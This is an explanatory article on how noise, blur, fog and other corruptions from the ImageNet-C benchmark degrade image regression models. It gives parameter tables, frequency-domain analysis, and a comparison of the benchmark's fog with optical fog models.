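# Image corruptions and regression models: why blur, noise and fog cause errors, and how the common-corruption benchmark measures them

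## Image regression and how the common-corruption benchmark works

Image regression is the task of predicting a number from a picture, such as a person's age from a portrait, the angle of a head, or the distance to each point in a street scene. Neural networks often do this well on photographs like those they trained on, but much worse when such photographs are noisy, blurred or foggy. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict age from clean pictures in UTKFace, a public collection of face photographs. When they added strong random noise to every pixel of UTKFace faces, the network's predictions missed the true age by 32 years on average. Guessing the average age for every face would have given a smaller squared error. The same network did much better on faces with zoom blur instead of noise, missing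 by under 8 years on average.

### What a regression model computes

Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression*, define an image regression model as a function from images to real numbers. The usual model has two parts. A feature extractor, which is most of the network, turns the image x into a vector z of internal values called features. The last layer then turns z into the answer:

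ŷ = w · z + b

Here w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, so the prediction ŷ is a weighted sum of the features plus b. Adachi and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, whose feature vector has 2,048 entries. The feature extractor contains whatever the network has learned about wrinkles or the shape of a jaw, and the last layer only computes the sum. Models that return a map of numbers, such as a distance for every pixel, have a more complex final stage, but they also compute their output from internal features.

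Training needs images x₁, …, x_N with known answers y₁, …, y_N. An optimiser adjusts the parameters of both parts to make the mean squared error small:

(1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Because the formula squares each error, one miss of 20 years counts as much as four misses of 10. Training therefore penalizes large errors heavily, but only on the images in the training set. If that set has no noisy faces, the formula doesn't constrain the model's estimates for them. An ordinary regression model also returns only a single number, so a bad age estimate looks the same as a good one. A classifier, which sorts images into classes, returns a probability for each class, and a spread-out set of probabilities can indicate that a prediction is unreliable.

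Statisticians call the mismatch between clean training faces and noisy test faces covariate shift. The inputs come from a different distribution, while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. With s for the source (training) conditions and t for the target (test) conditions:

pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), but pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x)

Image corruptions are, at least approximately, a form of covariate shift. Other shifts change the right answer for the same image. For example, a model that estimates house prices from photographs can fail after a market crash, even if the photographs look exactly as before, because the correct prices have changed. Adachi and colleagues call this concept drift and leave it for future work.

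### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Image corruptions such as snow do not depend on the model that processes the image, so a function that simulates snow needs only the image as input. Much research on fragile image models is instead about adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes that an attacker computes from a particular model to make it fail.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into formulas. Let f be a classifier, (x, y) a clean image with its label, c a corruption from a set C, and δ a perturbation whose size stays below a small budget b. Then:

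corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Corruption robustness therefore measures the average case, and adversarial robustness the worst case. A regression model doesn't predict a class, so the natural replacement for the probability is the expected size of the error, |f(c(x)) − y|. The worst case is then the maximum over perturbations instead of the minimum. In their survey *Larger is not Better*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) add that corruptions are visible distortions, while adversarial noise is normally too faint for a person to notice.

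Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that speech researchers had long tested recognisers mainly against street noise and background chatter, which are common, and much less against audio crafted to fool the system.

The average in the definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody has those frequencies for cameras in general, and they would differ between cameras (an indoor camera is never exposed to snow). The benchmark instead weights its corruption types equally. The resulting average is a fair way to compare two models, but it does not estimate the error a model will make on images from a given camera in use, which is one reason to look at the corruptions separately.

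### The benchmark and its rules

Before 2018, researchers studying this problem mostly chose their own distortions. One group used impulse noise to make a commercial image-recognition service fail, and another compared people and networks on Gaussian noise and blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed test so that researchers couldn't change the criteria or report only favorable results. They published a first version in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which their 2019 paper supersedes.

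Hendrycks and Dietterich started from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 object classes, and ran every photograph through 15 corruption functions at five strengths each. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted copies of the whole set, or 3.75 million images. The 15 corruption types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. They stored the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the Gaussian-noise images have some JPEG compression.

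An early result in "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" shows why a separate test seemed necessary. Years of progress on clean images had barely changed how much accuracy models lost to corruption. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning era in 2012, misclassified 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs, while the later ResNet-50 misclassified only 23.9%. Yet the increase in errors caused by corruption was about 5% larger for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, on average across the 15 types.

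The scores are meaningful only if the model has not trained on the test corruptions. Under the 2018 version, a network should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages such training, and researchers should state clearly whether they did it. They may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring. The rule is based on earlier experiments, cited in both versions, in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not become good at handling other types. A model trained on all 15 corruption types could therefore score very well and still fail on a new one.

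Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per family, for developers to tune on. Speckle noise is grain that grows with the brightness of the pixel, and Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours more or less vivid. Researchers sometimes swap the two sets. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), a paper on adapting models at test time, trains a single add-on component on the fifteen standard types and tests it on the four extra ones. This is a legitimate check, but probably an easier one than it sounds, because speckle noise closely resembles Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur closely resembles defocus blur.

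### The fifteen corruptions

Three of the types are noise. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel value and resembles the grain of a picture taken in low light. Shot noise occurs because light is discrete, so the number of photons a sensor counts fluctuates. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, with pixels of extreme value scattered over the image, and can result from bit errors.

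The benchmark includes four types of blur. Defocus blur occurs when the lens is out of focus. Frosted glass blur imitates the view through a frosted window. Motion blur occurs when the camera moves quickly, and it smears the image along one direction. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves rapidly toward an object, and it smears the image outward from the centre.

In the weather family, snow obstructs the view with falling flakes, frost imitates ice crystals on a lens or window, and fog covers the scene with an uneven pale layer. Brightness also belongs to this family because it varies with the intensity of daylight.

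The last family, digital, is varied. Contrast depends on the lighting and the photographed object's colour. Elastic transformation stretches or contracts small regions of the image, and Hendrycks and Dietterich don't name a real event that causes it. Pixelation occurs when software enlarges a low-resolution picture. JPEG compression discards detail to save space, which leaves artifacts.

The division of corruptions into families is a convention. Wang and colleagues list brightness under digital, so a "weather average" in one paper may not cover the same corruptions as in another. The functions also cover only part of the real conditions they represent. In YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, the brightness function only brightens images and the contrast function only reduces contrast, so the set doesn't include dusk or harsh, high-contrast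 light.

Real corruptions vary even at a fixed strength, and Hendrycks and Dietterich built in random variation where they could. In YAMLE's copy of the code, each image gets new random values for the three noises and a new cloud pattern for fog. Frost uses a random crop from one of several frost photos. Motion blur has a random angle, and snow, frosted glass blur and elastic transformation also involve chance. The other six (defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression) change a given image the same way every time. Anyone who generates a new corrupted test set should therefore save the images or fix the random seed. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, a guide to running the test in an object-detection toolbox, warns that results may vary slightly because of this randomness.

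### What a severity level means

Level 1 is the mildest and level 5 the strongest, and MMDetection uses level 0 for the clean image. For each corruption, the level selects one of five preset settings in the code, so level 3 fog doesn't necessarily do as much harm as level 3 blur.

Adachi and colleagues applied the noise and the zoom blur to the face-age model, both at level 5, and the average error was 32 years with the noise and under 8 with the blur. Mild levels can have almost no effect. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) covers all 75 combinations of corruption and level on CIFAR-10-C, the edition of the benchmark for 32-pixel photographs. The classifier in that study stayed at least 90% accurate under brightness at levels 1 to 3, and under fog, contrast and defocus blur at level 1.

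A severity level fully describes a test only when the corruption and the image resolution are also given. YAMLE has separate settings for images of up to 32 pixels, of 64 pixels, and of anything larger. At level 5, the Gaussian noise is nearly four times as strong on the large images as on the smallest. Above 64 pixels, the same settings apply to every size, so a blur of ten pixels can wipe out the eyes in a small portrait but barely soften a large one. The first version of the benchmark paper also warns that tests on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

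Many papers skip the lower levels. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026), another study of test-time adaptation, uses level 5, the most severe, by default, with 5,000 images for each of the 15 types. Adachi and colleagues also used level 5 for their face images. Testing only at this level saves computation and makes differences between methods easy to see, but the scores don't show how a model behaves in light fog or on a slightly shaky shot.

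### Carrying the benchmark over to regression

The corruption functions don't depend on class labels, so researchers soon applied them to other tasks. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied all 15 types at all five levels to three detection datasets. Detection combines classification and regression, since a detector names each object and predicts the coordinates of a box around it. On corrupted images, standard detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their performance on clean images. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PoseBench*, tested 60 models for pose estimation, where the labels are the positions of body joints. They used ten corruption types, some from the original set and some new, including darkness.

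The procedure for a regression model runs as follows.

1. Train the model on clean images with numeric labels, and keep the test corruptions out of the training data.
2. Set aside labelled test images and measure the model's error on them as they are.
3. Apply one corruption at one level to every test image. Repeat for each corruption and level in the test, up to 75 times.
4. Give each corrupted image the numeric label of the clean image it came from.
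5. Run the unchanged model on each corrupted copy and compute its error there, for example the mean absolute error in years.
6. Report the error for each corruption separately, next to the clean error, before taking any average.

Adachi and colleagues used a shortened version of the benchmark, with only the highest severity level and 13 of the 15 corruption types, leaving out frost and frosted glass blur. Ma and colleagues averaged over all five levels. Results reported as "robustness to common corruptions" can therefore come from quite different tests.

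Most people who build such a test use existing functions. The original code was made for ImageNet's standard format, which suits neither a tight face crop nor a wide street scene, so Michaelis and colleagues released imagecorruptions, a Python library that extends the code to greyscale and to images of any size and shape. According to its PyPI page, the whole interface is a single function, corrupt, which takes an image, the name of a corruption and a severity from 1 to 5, and returns the altered image. The page repeats the rule that the corruptions are for testing and not for training, and recommends that anyone who trains on them anyway use the four validation corruptions as the test. The library has its own versions of motion blur and snow, because the original ones relied on outside software, so its scores may differ slightly from those of the original code.

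### The assumption that the answer stays the same

Step 4 reuses the clean label, which is correct only if the corruption leaves the true answer unchanged. ImageNet-C relies on the same assumption. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes the dataset as keeping the original labels and the original 1,000-class task. The assumption is easy to accept there, because adding snow to a picture of a frog doesn't change the correct class. Numeric labels are finer, so the assumption needs to be checked for each regression task.

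A corruption is a fair test only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. This is true for age estimation, since noise, fog or a slight warp doesn't make a person older. It isn't true for a model that estimates visibility from a road camera, because added fog changes the visibility it should report.

Elastic transformation can make labels for positions or angles wrong because it moves the content of the image. In YAMLE's code for larger images, it combines small local ripples with a random stretch and tilt of the whole picture. The stretch moves its reference points by up to 10% of the image's width at level 1 and 20% at level 2, but only 2% at levels 3 to 5, so the "mild" levels shift the content most. A joint at the centre of the frame could end up well away from its recorded coordinates, and a model that located it perfectly would receive a large error. Depth maps have the same problem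 unless the tester warps them along with the picture. None of the ten corruption types that Ma and colleagues chose moves anything in the image, although one hides joints behind a mask.

Even when the label is still correct, a corrupted image may not contain enough information to determine it. When estimating a person's age from a photograph, for example, heavy noise hides fine skin texture and strong pixelation removes it, so even the best possible model would make larger errors than on the clean image. The error on corrupted images therefore reflects both the information the corruption destroyed and the model's failure to use what was left.

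## How noise and blur change an image

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Before applying noise or blur, the benchmark's code rescales these numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Noise shifts or replaces each number at random, while blur mixes it with the numbers around it. The table lists the settings from YAMLE's copy of the code for all seven noise and blur types, plus speckle noise and Gaussian blur, the extra types for tuning. The five levels apply to images larger than 64 pixels, and the last column gives level 5 for images of up to 32 pixels.

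| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Level 5, small images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | spread σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Shot noise | photon count c | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 50 |
| Impulse noise | share replaced p | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Speckle noise | spread σ | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Defocus blur | disc radius r, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1.5 |
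| Frosted glass blur | blur σ, in pixels | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Frosted glass blur | largest shift, in pixels | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Frosted glass blur | passes of swapping | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Motion blur | radius; σ | 10; 3 | 15; 5 | 15; 8 | 15; 12 | 20; 15 | 9; 2.5 |
| Zoom blur | largest enlargement, roughly | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Gaussian blur | σ, in pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

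*OODFace* (2024), a robustness benchmark for face recognition, uses the same large-image values for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and motion blur on portraits.

### The noise formulas

Gaussian noise adds a random number n to each value x:

x′ = clip(x + n), with n drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The clip function sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The code draws a separate n for each colour channel, so the grain is coloured. In a real camera, much of this noise comes from the sensor's electronics. It matters most in dim light, when the camera has to amplify the noise along with a weak signal.

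At level 5, the noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.38. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet models uses a standard deviation of about 0.23 for pixel values in photographs, so the noise varies about 1.7 times as much as the picture. The noise also pushes a mid-grey value of 0.5 below 0 or above 1 about 19% of the time, and clipping then sets that value to 0 or 1.

Clipping at 0 and clipping at 1 cancel out on average for mid-grey, but not for black, because a negative n leaves a black pixel black while a positive n brightens it. Strong Gaussian noise therefore raises the average value of a black area from 0 to about 0.15 and lowers that of a white area from 1 to about 0.85, which shrinks the gap between them by about 30%. Dark greys also brighten and light greys darken; a grey of 0.1, for example, rises to about 0.21. At level 1, black rises only to about 0.03.

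Shot noise imitates the counting of photons:

x′ = clip(K / c), with K drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean c · x

The setting c is the average number of photons that a pixel at full brightness collects. A Poisson count K has a variance equal to its mean, so the noisy pixel value K / c has a standard deviation of √(x / c), where x is the original value. Bright areas therefore get more noise than dark ones, and pure black gets none. At level 5, c is 3 and the standard deviation at mid-grey is 0.41, close to that of Gaussian noise at the same level. With c this low, every colour value in the clipped image must be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. Clipping affects only values above 1, because a photon count cannot be negative, and it lowers white to about 0.78 on average.

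Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, keeps most values exactly as they were and destroys the rest:

x′ = x with probability 1 − p, and otherwise 0 or 1 with equal chance

The code treats the three colour channels of a pixel separately. At level 5 it replaces 27% of the values, so about 61% of the pixels have at least one wrong channel. A replaced value keeps no information about the original, whereas a value with Gaussian noise keeps some. Speckle noise multiplies the random number by the pixel's value and adds the result to that value: x′ = clip(x + x · n).

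### The blur procedures

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc. The defocus function imitates this with a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The kernel, or grid of weights, is a disc with equal weights inside and a slightly softened rim. At level 5, each new pixel is an average of more than 300 original ones.

The motion blur kernel is a line of 2 × radius + 1 pixels, so it is 21 pixels long at level 1 and 41 at level 5. The weights along the line follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. YAMLE replaces the original motion blur with its own version, which rotates a vertical line by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction. The image therefore smears mostly up and down, which blurs horizontal forehead lines more than vertical creases.

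Zoom blur averages the image with copies of itself enlarged in steps of 1% to 3%. At level 5, a point 100 pixels from the centre smears outward over about 30 pixels, but the centre stays sharp. This may be one reason why the face-age model of Adachi and colleagues performed much better under zoom blur than under noise, since the face is in the middle of a portrait.

Frosted glass blur applies a light Gaussian blur, swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours up to a few pixels away, and then blurs the image again. This makes edges ragged as well as soft, so it adds some false detail along with the blur.

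### Spatial frequency and the defocus disc

Any image is a sum of striped patterns in which brightness rises and falls smoothly, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. The Fourier transform computes how strong each pattern is. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of light-dark cycles per pixel, or per image width. Broad shapes and gradual shading consist mostly of low frequencies, while sharp edges, hair and skin texture require high ones.

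One full cycle takes at least two pixels, so the highest frequency an image can hold is 0.5 cycles per pixel. For an image 224 pixels wide, this is 112 cycles per image. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), a study of which frequencies image classifiers depend on, uses this value as its upper limit.

Frequencies make blur easy to analyse, because a convolution multiplies the strength of each pattern by a fixed factor H. For a disc of radius r and a pattern of frequency f:

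H(f) = 2 J₁(2πrf) / (2πrf)

J₁ is a Bessel function, a wave that gradually dies away. H is close to 1 for very broad patterns, which means that they pass through almost unchanged. It first reaches 0 when 2πrf is about 3.83, so the first pattern to disappear has frequency

f ≈ 0.61 / r

With r = 10, f is 0.061 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 16 pixels. Patterns that repeat every 16 pixels vanish, while those that repeat every 32 pixels keep about 59% of their strength and those that repeat every 64 keep about 88%. Patterns slightly finer than 16 pixels remain at 13% strength or less, with light and dark swapped. At level 1, where r is 3, the coarsest pattern to vanish repeats every 5 pixels.

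Suppose a face fills 200 pixels of a 224-pixel portrait, so that each pixel covers roughly 0.7 millimetres of skin. The fine lines around the eyes are only a few millimetres apart, and level 5 defocus blur removes nearly all of them. An age model then has to rely on the features that remain, such as the softened outlines of the hairline and jaw.

For a distant car on a road, edges matter more than repeating patterns. The blur disc turns a sharp edge into a ramp 20 pixels wide. If the car covers only 10 by 10 pixels, then even at its centre, less than a third of the pixels being averaged belong to the car, and the rest are road and sky. A model that estimates distance from the car's apparent size can no longer locate the edges it needs to measure that size.

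Gaussian blur multiplies each frequency f by H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²), which falls steadily toward 0 as f rises but never reaches it. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) uses this formula to show that Gaussian blur always weakens the high band by at least as large a proportion as the low band. In its measurements, blur cut high-band energy by 51%. Motion blur depends on direction and leaves stripes parallel to the movement almost intact. Zoom and frosted glass blur have no single H because their effect varies across the image.

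### The spectrum of a corruption

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this kind of analysis to compare the benchmark's corruptions. They subtracted each clean image X from its corrupted version C(X), which left only the change. They then took the Fourier transform F of the difference and averaged its magnitude over the CIFAR-10 validation images, at severity level 3:

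spectrum at (i, j) = average over X of |F(C(X) − X)[i, j]|

Gaussian noise had a flat spectrum, with equal strength at every vertical and horizontal frequency. Many of the blurs changed mainly the higher frequencies, while fog and contrast changed mainly the low ones.

The noise has a flat spectrum, meaning it is equally strong on average at every spatial frequency, because the code draws each pixel's random number independently. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar values, which makes broad patterns strong and fine ones weak. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) found that the variance of CIFAR-10 images, and of images from a small ImageNet subset, falls roughly as a power of frequency. The noise therefore hides fine patterns while barely disturbing broad ones, and it hides broader and broader patterns as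 σ grows.

For blur, the Fourier transform of the difference between the blurred and original images is (H − 1) · F(X), where H is the transform of the blur kernel and F(X) is the transform of the original image. This is close to zero at low frequencies, where H is close to 1, so blur mainly changes higher frequencies. Photographs contain little energy at those frequencies, so the change is small in absolute terms. Yin and colleagues therefore call a corruption "high-frequency" only relative to the spectrum of natural images.

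*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the label differently. It calls Gaussian blur its low-frequency corruption, presumably because blur preserves low frequencies. The two papers' descriptions of what blur does are consistent, but anyone comparing their results has to check how each paper uses the label.

*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) applies a version of this method to models that answer questions about images. This version squares the magnitudes, so that the values summed over all frequencies equal the mean squared change per pixel. The resulting spectrum shows how much a corruption alters the image and at which scales.

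The spectrum of C(X) − X doesn't show how patterns line up in the image, and this can matter a great deal. When Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, the classifier became worse at handling fog. The spectrum also doesn't show whether a corruption added a pattern or removed it, because patterns added by noise and patterns deleted by blur both appear as differences.

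### Which frequencies disturb a trained model

A corruption can alter frequencies that a model ignores, so Yin and colleagues also measured the models. They added one striped pattern at a time to the test images:

X′ = X + r · v · U

U is a single pattern scaled to a total size of 1, v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. A Fourier heat map plots the classification error for each pattern, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

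On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, normally trained models made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, v was 15.7, or a typical change of about 0.07 per value over 224 by 224 pixels, which is slightly less than the mildest Gaussian noise in the benchmark. Some of these patterns still reduced the normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% on clean images to below 30%.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained and tested classifiers on ImageNet images containing only high frequencies. People could see almost nothing in these images, but the classifiers still reached more than 50% accuracy. Fine patterns evidently carry information about the label, and ordinary training does not discourage a network from using them. The same should hold for a regression model, since minimizing the mean squared error also favors any pattern that helps predict the target on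 clean training images. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, trace part of the damage to the first layer, where filters that respond to texture produce erratic outputs when the image is noisy.

Sensitivity to high frequencies is only part of the problem, because a filter that removes them reduces errors without eliminating them. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a filter in front of it that kept only a 45-by-45 square of the lowest frequencies. Accuracy rose from 42% to 60% under frosted glass blur and from 50% to 58% under defocus blur. Under Gaussian noise it rose only from 45% to 49%, even though the filter removes about 96% of the noise energy. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 71%.

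The filtered model probably gains little on noise because the 4% of the noise that gets through falls on exactly the frequencies the model depends on. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports a similar result for a classifier trained with a penalty on large weights, which pushed it toward low frequencies. This classifier handled reduced resolution better than an ordinary one, but its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise. It is therefore a mistake to treat noise as a purely high-frequency problem, as people often do.

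### Transformers, depth models and other revisions

The 2019 heat maps describe classifiers trained on two datasets. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, tested how far the result generalises. They used the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find the effect of a very small change at each frequency, rather than adding visible stripes. CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high frequencies, ImageNet models generally to middle frequencies, and models trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, to low frequencies.

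The frequencies a model was sensitive to also depended on its architecture. A Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them all to one another, was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while InceptionV3, an older convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. Training can change this sensitivity even when the architecture stays the same. *FastDINOv2* (2025) made heat maps like those of Yin and colleagues for transformers that learn without labels. A training schedule that starts with coarse images lowered the error near the centre of the map and raised it at middle to high frequencies.

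A face-age or depth model may therefore have its own profile. *SPACE-CLIP* (2026) offers some direct evidence for depth. Its decoder estimates the distance to each point from the features of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. The experimenters filtered those features, which form a 14 by 14 grid of patches, on 200 indoor images and measured the error as a share of the true distance. Removing the finer variation across the grid raised the error at object boundaries by about 0.01 to 0.02, depending on the layer. Removing the coarser variation raised the error over the whole image by 0.015 to 0.09.

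So the decoder needs both, but the coarse layout matters more for the overall error. The experiment filtered features rather than pixels, so it doesn't show how blur in a photograph would affect the model.

Corruptions may rank differently in difficulty for regression models than for classifiers. Of the 12 ImageNet corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested, zoom blur was the hardest for the normally trained ResNet-50, with 37% accuracy averaged over the five severity levels, compared with 45% for Gaussian noise. For the face-age model, zoom blur was much less harmful than Gaussian noise.

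### False detail and missing detail

Noise and blur both disturb an image's fine detail. *FSANet* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, found that noise raised the energy in the upper half of the frequency range, which carries fine detail, and blur lowered it, averaged over 100 images. The paper's encoder damped most of the energy that noise had added, but the loss from blur carried through to its features.

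Losing detail lowers a model's accuracy to the extent that the model relied on that detail. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) filtered the inputs of trained networks and found that the networks rely mainly on low frequencies. Moderate blur should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and Krishnamachari and colleagues' results fit this. They tested a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet classes after removing all patterns above a cutoff frequency. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.2% with a cutoff of 37 cycles per image, and to 54.2% with a cutoff of 20. Level 5 defocus blur first cancels patterns at about 14 cycles per image, so it reaches well into the range that this classifier relied on.

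The false detail that noise adds can cause errors even if the model relies mostly on broad shapes. Clean photographs have so little energy at high frequencies that a modest amount of noise raises it above the level in any training image.

Noise and blur also differ in what an ideal model could recover. Averaging over many pixels reduces independent noise. Over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, a σ of 0.38 falls to about 0.024 (ignoring clipping), so the broad shapes in a very noisy portrait remain measurable. Averaging cannot restore a pattern that the defocus disc has multiplied by zero. Sharpening can amplify patterns that survive faintly, but it also amplifies any noise. Strong defocus makes skin look smooth at any age, whereas noise leaves the wrinkles in the image under equally fine grain.

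## How fog, contrast changes and JPEG compression change an image

The weather and digital families contain eight corruptions. Fog, contrast and brightness change pixel values over broad areas, while snow and frost cover parts of the scene. JPEG compression and pixelation reduce detail within small squares, and elastic transformation moves the image's content. The table lists YAMLE's settings for all eight, plus saturate, the extra digital corruption used for tuning. As in the table for noise and blur, the five levels apply to images larger than 64 pixels.

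| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Level 5, small images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | cloud strength a | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fog | smoothness of cloud | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| Frost | weight of image | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Frost | weight of frost photo | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Snow | mean of random layer; cut-off | 0.1; 0.5 | 0.2; 0.5 | 0.55; 0.9 | 0.55; 0.85 | 0.55; 0.85 | 0.3; 0.65 |
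| Snow | enlargement of flakes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Snow | streak radius; σ | 10; 4 | 12; 4 | 12; 8 | 12; 8 | 12; 12 | 14; 12 |
| Snow | weight of unwhitened image | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | amount added b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Contrast | factor c | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| JPEG compression | quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 40 |
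| Pixelation | scale | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Elastic transformation | ripple strength, in image widths | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Elastic transformation | ripple smoothing σ, in image widths | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Elastic transformation | largest stretch, in image widths | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Saturate | colour multiplier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 2.5 |
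| Saturate | colour offset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

YAMLE's fog function accepts only image widths that are powers of two, so it rejects the common width of 224 pixels. Its frost function raises an error for images larger than 64 pixels. The imagecorruptions library has neither limit.

### The benchmark's fog

Hendrycks and Dietterich draw their fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces a random cloud texture P in four steps:

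1. Start with a very coarse grid of values.
2. Give the centre of each square the average of its four corners plus a random offset.
3. Fill in the midpoints of the sides in the same way, from their four nearest neighbours.
4. Halve the spacing, shrink the random offsets, and repeat until every pixel has a value.

The code then rescales the cloud to run from 0 to 1. The smoothness setting controls how much the offsets shrink each time the spacing halves. A setting of 2 reduces them to a quarter, which makes a soft cloud with little fine texture. The level 5 setting of 1.4 reduces them only to about half, so the cloud is much rougher.

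The function adds the cloud to the image and scales the sum back down:

x′ = (x + a · P) · m / (m + a)

Here m is the brightest value in the image. It is usually close to 1, and the formula then simplifies to

x′ = t · x + (1 − t) · P, with t = 1 / (1 + a)

The number t is the share of the original contrast that remains. It is 0.40 at level 1, 0.33 at level 2, 0.29 at levels 3 and 4, and 0.25 at level 5. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the roughness of the cloud.

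At level 5, the scene, from black to white, therefore spans only 0.25 of the brightness range, while the cloud spans 0.75. The random cloud is the strongest pattern in the corrupted image. The corruption can also darken parts of the scene, such as a white wall, which drops to a dark grey of about 0.25 where P is close to 0.

### Real fog and distance

In real fog, droplets scatter some of the light on its way from an object to the camera, and they also scatter surrounding light into the camera. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses the standard optical model, based on Koschmieder's law:

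I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

I is the foggy image, J is the clear image, and A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera. It falls with the distance d, and falls faster in thicker fog, which has a larger attenuation coefficient β.

Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) defines this as the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05, or 2.996/β. Fog officially means visibility below 1 kilometre, so β must be at least about 0.003 per metre. *SynFog* (2024), a dataset of simulated driving scenes, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which give visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres.

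The benchmark's formula has the same form as the optical law, but it uses the same t everywhere and replaces A with the random cloud. In the optical law, t depends on distance and A is usually a constant.

On a road in fog with β = 0.02, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast, a car 50 metres away keeps 37%, and a car 150 metres away keeps 5%. Level 5 of the benchmark leaves all three cars with 25%, which matches the optical law only at about 69 metres. It makes closer objects too faint and more distant ones too clear.

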